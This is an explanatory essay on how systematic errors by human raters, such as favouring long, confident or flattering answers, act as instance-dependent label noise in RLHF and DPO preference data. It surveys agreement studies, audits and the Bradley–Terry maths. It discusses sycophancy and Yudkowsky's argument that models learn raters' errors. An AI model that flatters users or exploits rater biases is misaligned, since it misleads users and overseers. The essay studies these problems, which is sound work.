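# Systematic rater error in human preference data, treated as instance-dependent label noise

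## What is a preference label, and what does it mean for a rater to be wrong?

Human preference data record which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. AI developers use them to train language models towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity, tact or helpfulness. The people who make the judgements, known as raters or annotators, sometimes pick the worse response. This is a case of what statisticians call label noise, where a learner has to infer from partly false labels what it would have learned from true ones. The difficulty depends on how the mistakes arise. If raters make mistakes at random, the mistakes favour neither response, and with enough data the better one is still chosen more often. But if raters err more on hard items, or lean towards answers that are longer, more confident or more flattering, the mistakes have a pattern, and a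 model can learn that pattern along with the preferences.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. The classic way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects preference pairs and fits a reward model to them, which can then score any response. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the scores are only reliable on text that resembles the reward model's training data.

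The data hold choices and no scores, so the second step needs an assumption that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula then puts the chance that a rater prefers A at about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. At these scores, a recorded choice of B narrows the gap between them about 2.7 times as strongly as a choice of A widens it.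 Over many labels on this pair, the two effects balance when 73% of the labels favour A. If some other share favours A, the scores move until the predicted probability matches that share, and the loss does not distinguish mistaken choices from considered ones.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method (DPO) rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the best language model under the drift penalty has a known form, and inverting that form expresses the reward of a response as

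β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Because Bradley–Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and what remains is the same loss as before with the language model's own probabilities in place of scores. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF but makes the same assumption about raters, and their mistakes reach the language model with no step in between.

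Preference training is now one stage among several. According to Lambert, developers use it for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while a newer stage automatically rewards the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI models also supply some of the preference judgements, but the leading developers have not published what share.

### A model of rater error

A label can be wrong only relative to a standard. The clean label of a pair is the judgement the rater would give without error, and "without error" can mean in agreement with a verified fact, with an expert who checked both responses, or with the view the rater would reach given enough time and information. These standards can conflict. For example, a rater who prefers a warm but mistaken medical answer to a curt and accurate one may be reporting their taste correctly but be wrong about the facts.

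A clean label also doesn't mean that the chosen response is correct. Lambert points out that the response only has to be better than the alternative. If one response gets a date wrong by a year and the other by a century, the clean label marks the first as preferred.

With the standard fixed, the noise model needs three numbers for each pair. Let p be the clean probability that the first response is better. Let e1 be the flip rate when the clean label is "first", meaning the chance that the record nevertheless has "second", and let e2 be the flip rate in the other direction. The probability q that the record has "first" is then

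q = (1 − e1)p + e2(1 − p)

The first term counts the clean "first" labels that stay unchanged, and the second counts the clean "second" labels that are flipped to "first". *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this relation for flip rates that may differ on every item. It requires e1 + e2 to be less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, q equals e2 whatever p is, so the label carries no information. The transition matrix is the table of the two flip rates and the probabilities that each label is recorded correctly.

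The value of p need not be 0 or 1. Menon and colleagues allow the clean label to be uncertain and use "noise" only for the extra uncertainty that labelling adds. In the worked example, 27% of clean labels favour B, and the raters who gave them are in the minority but have not made a mistake.

Noise is uniform when one flip rate holds for every item and both labels. It is class-conditional when e1 and e2 may differ from each other but stay the same across items. It is instance-dependent when the flip rates vary from item to item. Menon and colleagues use the last term more narrowly, for the case where the two flip rates of each item are equal, and the distinction deserves attention because the two cases behave so differently. With equal flip rates e, the formula rearranges to

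q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

so the noise pulls the recorded probability towards one half without carrying it across, provided e is below one half. Take the pair with p = 0.73 and a flip rate of 10% both ways. The recorded probability falls to 0.68 and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to 0.78, with A still ahead. Now suppose B is the longer response, and raters miss A's superiority 40% of the time but miss B's only 5% of the time. The recorded probability drops to 0.45, the fitted gap becomes −0.19, and the reward model ranks B first. More labels of the same kind only make it surer of the wrong order.

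When the clean label is certain, for example because A is verifiably better, only one of e1 and e2 applies to that item, so the two can't be contrasted there. A bias towards long answers then shows up across items, as a flip rate that is high on pairs where the longer answer is worse and low on pairs where it is better. Two further terms apply whether or not the clean label is certain. Difficulty-driven error is more frequent on hard items but favours neither response. Directional error favours responses with some feature, such as length or confidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of directional error in which a labeller rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

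The best-known early treatment of rater error is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula on its own implies that people almost never err when the gap in reward is large. The team found this implausible, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. A random answer between two options is right half the time, so the flip rate is 5%, not the 10% people often cite. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers a given clip, the adjusted probability is q = 0.9p + 0.05. The adjustment matters most for pairs with a large score gap. A single label that contradicts a gap of 10 adds a loss of about 10 under plain Bradley–Terry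 and about 3 with the adjustment, which keeps one careless click from moving the scores far. This was sensible for short video clips, but it fixed the error rate at the same value for every pair, easy or hard.

### What random ordering does to the noise

Much of the theory of label noise developed around classes with a fixed meaning, such as spam and legitimate mail, where one class can naturally have more errors than the other. In a preference pair, the class is "the first response is better", but the order of the responses is arbitrary, and swapping them flips the label.

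Suppose a rater tends to click on the first response, so the flip rate is 5% when the first is truly better and 25% when the second is. This is class-conditional noise. If a coin toss decides the order of every pair, then when A is truly better, it appears first half the time, with a 5% chance of error, and second half the time, with a 25% chance. The overall error rate is 15%, and it is the same when B is truly better. The noise is therefore uniform when the labels are A and B rather than first and second.

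*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the argument and uses it to justify a family of noise-resistant losses. In the paper's illustration, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. The flip rate is zero for those pairs and 50% for the others, so the equivalent uniform rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The reduction to a uniform rate holds for each individual pair only if the responses were in random order when the rater saw them, a condition the proof obscures by averaging over the dataset. If the order was fixed, the pairs in the illustration would keep flip rates of zero and 50%, even if the file were reshuffled afterwards.

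The paper's motivating example also fits the lemma poorly. It describes a rater who favours responses from GPT-4 over responses from GPT-3.5 regardless of quality, and the paper treats this as class-conditional noise. Under random ordering, however, GPT-4's response comes first only half the time. The bias depends on which model wrote the response, which is a property of the item, so shuffling does not remove it. The same is true of a bias towards long or confident responses. Even a habit of clicking on the first response still has a systematic effect after shuffling if the habit is stronger on hard pairs, because the error rate then depends on difficulty. Any systematic error that remains once the order is random must therefore depend on the item.

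Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build a training method on this view. They object that a fixed flip rate ignores how the chance of error depends on the content being judged. In their model, the rater first forms a true preference, which distraction or malicious editing, for example, may then flip. They estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in length. Because the order of the responses is arbitrary, they require the features to stay the same when the responses are swapped. This is reasonable, but it forces the flip rate to be the same whichever response the rater truly prefers. The model can therefore describe raters who tire over long texts, but not raters who are biased towards the longer response.

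Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had put the more pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best predictor of human answers therefore predicts the errors too, so a model that learns human feedback accurately learns an inaccurate description of what people want. In the notation above, the learner fits q when its developers wanted p, which follows from the Bradley–Terry loss whenever the two differ. Whether raters' errors are that regular is an empirical question, and the essay gives no measurements. Yudkowsky also claims that maximising the learned reward would kill the operators, but that claim needs further premises about how powerful the optimiser is.

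### Disagreement, unstable answers and missing preferences

Two raters can disagree about a pair without either being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. After setting aside ties and faint preferences, they found disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, allowing several per pair. Differences in verbosity were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, were a cause in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste and should not be treated as noise.

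This is persuasive as a finding about disagreement, although the causes are the researchers' own interpretation of the pairs. It is less informative about error. If all four raters believe the same confidently stated falsehood, the pair counts as high agreement and is left out of the sample. Directional error may well do the most damage on those pairs.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts annotation responses into four categories, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people regularly answer questions they have no opinion about. A genuine preference is a real attitude that stays stable when the question is repeated later or reworded, though it is sometimes only loosely formed. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it carries some information but changes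 with context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as when the rater misreads it. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but responds to satisfy the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for examples of these in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI conversations. They found 44 cases where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once, with a gap of at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the reply to a bare "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, probably because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only answers already known to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that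 57% of all preference labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choices between two concrete responses may be more consistent than these scores on a scale.

Their second result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The team interprets this as a directional bias towards permissive judgements. The pattern is evidence against symmetric noise, but consistent raters can still be inaccurate. Someone who scores every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the association may come from the limits of the scale. The team leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

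Asking each rater the same question more than once does not reveal whether different raters interpret it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Their labels conflict because they answered different questions, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions.

### Questions without a clean label

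One objection to the noise model is that subjective questions may have no clean label for the recorded one to depart from. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace this argument through research on language annotation. Methods dating back to Dawid and Skene (1979) assume that each item has one hidden true label and attribute every departure from it to the rater's unreliability. Critics reply that many texts have more than one valid reading, and that a majority vote can discard the better-informed one. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. A model that assumes one true label per item has to treat one of these groups as error-prone, and it may choose the wrong group if it relies on majority agreement.

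We can answer part of the objection by defining p as the share of a stated population whose considered view favours the first response. Honest disagreement is then part of p, and a flip occurs only when a person's recorded choice departs from their own considered view. This works for tastes that are reasonably stable, but it makes the clean label hard to observe, since someone has to find out what people think after reflection.

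This repair does not work for non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference to report. A rater who chooses by coin toss fits the formula, with e1 = e2 = ½, but then p refers to nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about richer noise models. They grant that a model with extra parameters for raters and items could fit their data. But they argue that an answer with no preference behind it should be excluded, a context-bound answer calls for a better question, and a genuine minority view should be represented, whereas a flip rate treats all three as the same thing.

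How well the noise model fits therefore depends on the question. It fits best where something outside the rater settles the answer, such as whether a proof holds, whether code runs, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g as instructed. It fits nearly as well where an expert with time could say which of two answers is more accurate. It also works acceptably for clear differences in quality, where even Ghafouri and colleagues think the usual conditions plausibly hold, namely that raters share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views and can express them through the task. The model applies to political neutrality or the tone of emotional support only after somebody has said whose considered view counts, and it does not apply to the merits of a greeting. Automatic rewards now cover many of the checkable tasks, so the remaining human labels probably lean towards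 questions where the model fits less well. But they still include a large middle group of open-ended answers that contain facts, where a rater can be plainly wrong and nobody has paid to check.

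## How often are raters wrong, and does error rise with difficulty?

Most published figures on rater reliability measure consistency, because it is cheap to measure. A developer can ask two people about the same pair and count how often they agree, or ask one person twice and count how often the answer stays the same. Measuring error is more expensive, because it requires comparing the recorded labels with reference labels, a smaller set made with more care or expertise and treated as clean. People often quote agreement figures as though they measured accuracy.

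### Why agreement does not measure error

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. On 80 of them, both pick the better response. On the other 20, both pick the worse response because it contains a fluent but false claim that neither rater checks. The raters agree on every pair, but each is wrong 20% of the time. If they repeat the task a week later and again skip the checking, each will give the same answers as before.

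Suppose two raters each err on 20% of pairs, at random and independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Their labels are more useful than those of raters who err on the same 20% of pairs, even though they look much worse by the usual measure, agreement, because a majority vote cancels independent mistakes but repeats shared ones.

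When each pair has one clean label, the rate at which two raters disagree puts a lower limit on their error. Exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. There is no matching upper limit, because both can be wrong on the same pair. The lower limit doesn't hold on matters of taste, where raters can disagree without either being wrong.

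Averaging over many raters makes the result more stable but not more accurate. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertising carried a label and 0.966 when it did not. A bias shared by most raters would appear in both halves and leave these figures just as high, and the paper warns that they do not define a ceiling on human performance.

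### How often raters agree

Some early figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, one of the first RLHF assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, and found that they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, though this doesn't mean they judged better. If every pair of responses had one correct label, 72.6% agreement would imply an average error rate of at least 13.7%, or about 16% if the raters erred equally often and independently.

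Agreement was lower on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies or, in a separate part of the dataset, the more harmful one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of these pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong on 37% of the pairs. If both groups erred equally often and independently, each was wrong on about a quarter. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

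Newer studies that collected fresh labels for HH-RLHF have found slightly less agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpful part. Their choices matched the original label 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha among the three was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers are equally common, that means two raters agree on about 62% of pairs. In a smaller experiment with 50 people, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that choices matched the original labels 56.1% of the time. Since coin tosses would match 50% of the time, either one set of labels contains a lot of error or neither response is really better in many of the pairs.

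Some of the disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. A rater who has to choose between a more useful answer and a safer one can pick either without making a mistake, and separate questions remove that choice.

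### Asking the same rater twice

Repeat tests are better suited to matters of taste because they compare a person's judgments with their own earlier ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a repeat test in which participants judged pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

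| First answer | Same side on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These raters were the best available authority on what they wanted, and the researchers had selected pairs whose two answers differed substantially, so near-identical responses don't explain the inconsistency. If each rater had a stable considered view of each pair and made independent errors, 68.0% consistency would correspond to a flip rate of 20%. However, the scale also offered "about the same", and a rater who moved from "slightly better" to that option presumably counted as inconsistent without having reversed their choice. The sample is also small, so the overall consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and a gap as large as the one between "slightly" and "much" would arise by chance about one time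 in six.

Raters also score near-identical items inconsistently. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them (20%). In PluriHarms, they compared each person's harm scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and 16.7% of these comparisons showed a difference of more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. The inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so a developer could not have screened these raters out in advance.

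Labels also depend on how raters are asked for their preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that when people scored two responses separately, the scores disagreed with a direct ranking of the same two responses in 60% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements may not be reversals, because two responses can receive equal scores. Still, preference pairs derived from scores may have quite different labels from pairs that raters compared directly.

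Wu's main experiment tested whether raters would notice if their answer was changed. After choosing between two responses, participants had to justify the choice on a new page. In four trials per person, the page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 trials. One had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The 91% measures how often participants let a swap pass. It is not a flip rate for preference labels, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of how bad they are. The participants had already made their choices, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary data collection. Some also noticed the swap without objecting, since nine people described it only in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment does undermine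 one common quality check, asking raters for a written reason. A plausible reason is weak evidence that the rater meant to choose that response, because a rater who clicks the wrong button may go on to defend the result.

### What the audits flag

Because few human reference labels are available, several teams have used models to look for wrong labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the rejected response scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on those labels. The team then had GPT-4 label a validation set. Among the 500 pairs with the most negative averages, GPT-4's label matched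 the rater's only 16.4% of the time.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) replaced these with eight leading public reward models. All eight contradicted the HH-RLHF label on 7.1% of pairs, and between five and seven contradicted it on another 18.7%. In one pair from the first group, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred a reply that suggested talking to the dog to find out what it needs over one that recommended a bed and toys.

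Yeh and colleagues also collected new human judgements, which makes their study more informative than a vote among models. They drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of model agreement and had three annotators judge all 160, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Where all eight models and most of the annotators contradicted the label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. Where the annotators disagreed among themselves, that share was only 2%, and 94% of cases were attributed to subjective questions, differing criteria or differing thresholds. Disagreement and clear error therefore seem to occur largely on different pairs, so a developer who discards the disputed pairs would keep most of the mistakes.

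According to the paper's own breakdown, 64% of the suspect labels in the group that all eight models contradicted were mistakes. The paper misdescribes this as 64% of human mistakes falling in that group. Since the group makes up 7.1% of the dataset, plain mistakes of this kind account for at most about 4.5% of all HH-RLHF labels, an estimate based on no more than 40 pairs. The study gives no corresponding estimate for the rest of the data. Its annotators also worked without strict definitions of "better", so their majority view is also an opinion and does not prove that the original label was wrong.

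In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited more datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with the predictions of a model trained on labels from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Entries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
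| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios, but there are two reasons not to read them as error rates. First, the model learns from the same raters it is supposed to check. For example, if raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one in 80 of 100 pairs, a model trained on their labels learns that confident answers win. The audit then flags only the 20 correct labels, because they conflict with the model's predictions, and reports 20% noise when the true figure is 80%.

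The second reason is that the team treated each response separately. For HelpSteer, where people rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, the team labelled a response positive if its rating was above the median and negative otherwise. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses the rater chose. Its 321,600 entries are about twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected, which suggests that each pair became one "chosen" entry and one "rejected" entry. The better of two poor answers would then have a positive label, and the program may well flag it because it looks like a bad answer, even though the rater made no mistake. A model given only one of the two responses will often fail to predict the label, which probably explains much of the gap between 39% for HH-RLHF and 4% for HelpSteer. The same problem applies to SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

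In HH-RLHF alone, 7%, 25% or 39% of labels are suspect, depending on the method and how many models' predictions must contradict a label. None of these figures is a measured error rate. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the dataset contains a noticeable number of clear mistakes, because human annotators confirmed some of them.

### Does error rise with difficulty?

The labels alone cannot show that people make more mistakes on hard pairs, however obvious this seems. Suppose 55% of raters prefer response A. The two responses may be almost equally good, with a clean probability of 0.55 and no errors. Or A may be clearly better, with a clean probability of 0.95, and raters may record the opposite of the clean label 44% of the time. The recorded labels look the same in both cases, but only the second involves difficulty-driven error. Researchers need to know the clean label to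 tell them apart.

When two responses are similar, it is hard to tell rater error from other causes of disagreement. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the original label matched GPT-4's choice in 95.6% of the 500 pairs whose scores most strongly favoured the rater's choice, but in only 54.4% of pairs with a score gap near zero. Because the ranking uses the rater's own label, mistaken labels fall to the bottom by construction, so the informative comparison is between the middle and the top. The low match in the middle could come from rater error, GPT-4's error, or pairs with little to choose between them. In one pair the team gives as an example of ambiguity, two replies to a request for a running routine ask "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "what kind of program are you looking for?", and it would be odd to call either choice a mistake.

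Better responses appear to be harder to rank. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on replies from the earliest model, 70% on replies selected by an earlier reward model, and 67% on replies from models trained with RLHF. The team took this to mean that good responses are harder to tell apart. That may be true for the raters, but the lower accuracy could equally come from the reward model, which had seen fewer high-quality examples, or from smaller differences between the responses. If the raters are the cause, the effect matters more now, because assistants have improved a lot since 2022 and raters mostly compare two competent answers.

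Some researchers have tried to observe difficulty directly by recording how people read. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which 24 participants read and judged pairs of responses to 360 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers picked the two most contrasting responses available, which produces clear differences in reading behaviour but leaves out the close calls, where difficulty should matter most.

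De Langis and colleagues used a cheaper substitute that works online, an interface that blurred the text until participants uncovered it with the mouse. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. They also moved between the prompt and the responses slightly more often, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. This fits the idea that some pairs are harder and that hard pairs produce more disagreement. However, the differences are small, and a direct test of one kind of difficulty did not support this idea, since people did not re-read more when the two responses were similar in meaning.

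Raters in the study often decided before reaching the end. Skipped words clustered towards the ends of responses, and raters skipped more of the response they went on to reject. When they re-read, they usually ended on the response they chose, which looks more like confirming a decision than testing it. Skimming had no significant link with disagreement. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality, but raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if all three stop reading before an error in the last sentence. This is probably more common with long texts, but the study did not test that and left out the longest 10% of items.

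Rater error is easiest to tell apart from taste on factual and specialist questions, where the evidence is suggestive but thin. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Checking a link takes only a click, so raters presumably miss errors that take expertise to spot even more often. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists gaps in knowledge and limited resources among the reasons raters misjudge, and connects them with reward models that give too little weight to factual correctness.

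*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, provides similar evidence. Its 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses, with about five assessments for each. An individual's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha of 0.320), while OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the human average (0.583). When the researchers inspected disagreements between o3 and the crowdworkers, they tended to side with o3, and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time. This judgement was informal, and the researchers had written o3's scoring instructions, so it is weaker evidence than a blind expert check.

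Time limits what raters can check. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, raters with at least a bachelor's degree spent about 180 seconds on each judgement. That is probably enough to read two answers carefully, but not to verify a legal citation or work through an unfamiliar proof. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which is reasonable pay for reading the answers but not for researching them.

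There is good evidence that raters disagree more on hard pairs. They are probably also wrong more often, but this has not been properly measured. A direct test would compare crowdworkers' labels with blind expert labels across pairs of graded difficulty, and none of these studies does that. It is also doubtful that errors on hard pairs favour neither response, as the definition of difficulty-driven error requires. A rater who cannot tell which of two medical answers is correct still has to choose, and few people choose at random. Most rely on some feature they can see, and if they mostly rely on the same one, they will agree often on hard pairs and their errors will favour the same kind of response.

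## Do length, confidence and flattery lead raters to the worse answer?

Raters can see at a glance how long an answer is, how sure it sounds, whether it agrees with the user and how it is laid out. Most studies of these four features measured which answers people choose, and only a few also checked whether the chosen answers were worse.

### When a taste becomes an error

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. If the longer answer is better in 60% of the pairs, they may have made no mistakes. But suppose it is better in only half of the pairs, and raters choose it 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. They still choose the longer answer 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), but one label in five is wrong.

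A rater who picks the more detailed of two accurate answers is expressing a taste. Picking the longer answer is an error only if that answer is worse by a standard fixed in advance, for example because it contains a false claim. The informative pairs are therefore those in which the longer, more confident or more flattering answer is the worse one by that standard. Labels alone cannot identify these pairs, as a later section explains, so a study must check answers against facts, consult experts or use specially edited answers.

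### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer in a pair was marked as better. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions, and 59.6% in a set built from technical questions on StackExchange, where site users' votes decide the label. The highest rate, 63.1%, was in RLCD, a dataset that has no raters. Its makers prompted a model for a good answer and a deliberately bad one, and marked the good one as preferred.

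Good answers probably just tend to be longer, since the link between length and preference is strongest where no rater's taste was involved. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may reflect how informative an answer is. The figure for human raters, 55.7%, is also modest. Even if length were unrelated to quality in WebGPT, it would only mean that raters err about 11 percentage points more often when the longer answer is worse than when it is better.

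Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people gave longer answers higher quality scores, but only until the answers became repetitive.

A more direct test is to add words without adding content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 across the five features, which means raters slightly disliked them on average. This average doesn't isolate length, but it fits the idea that people who choose longer answers in ordinary data do so mostly for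 the extra content.

### Confident tone

The evidence that raters make real errors is stronger for confidence. Hosking and colleagues asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, except in a baseline condition that left the tone alone. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Because changing the tone might also change the number of errors, the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding answers that refused the request.

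| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the answers became more confident, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors, while the researchers found more. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. This happened even though the workers had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

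Hosking and colleagues used a small sample. Their percentages imply that they checked between 48 and 59 answers for each tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% is from 6 answers to 14, which could be chance. They also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. But even if the true error rate had been the same for every tone, the workers would still have missed more errors in the confident answers.

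This is error by a factual standard, but the raters were spotting mistakes rather than choosing between two answers. Perceived assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more confident. The cautious answers received the lowest scores, but 24% of them refused the request, compared with 3.5% at baseline, and a refusal is a good reason for a low score. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. These results make it likely that raters sometimes choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, but they don't provide a flip rate.

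The models in this experiment are from 2023. The weakness probably persists with newer models because it is in the readers, who may find a rare error in a fluent answer even harder to notice.

### Agreement with the user

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, covers both praising the user and endorsing the user's beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters preferred it, using 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these comparisons. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained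 on the same data.

With everything else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. These results do not show that raters preferred worse answers, because the user's beliefs may have been correct. The crowdworkers were also playing the user themselves, so a response that matched the user's views often matched the rater's own.

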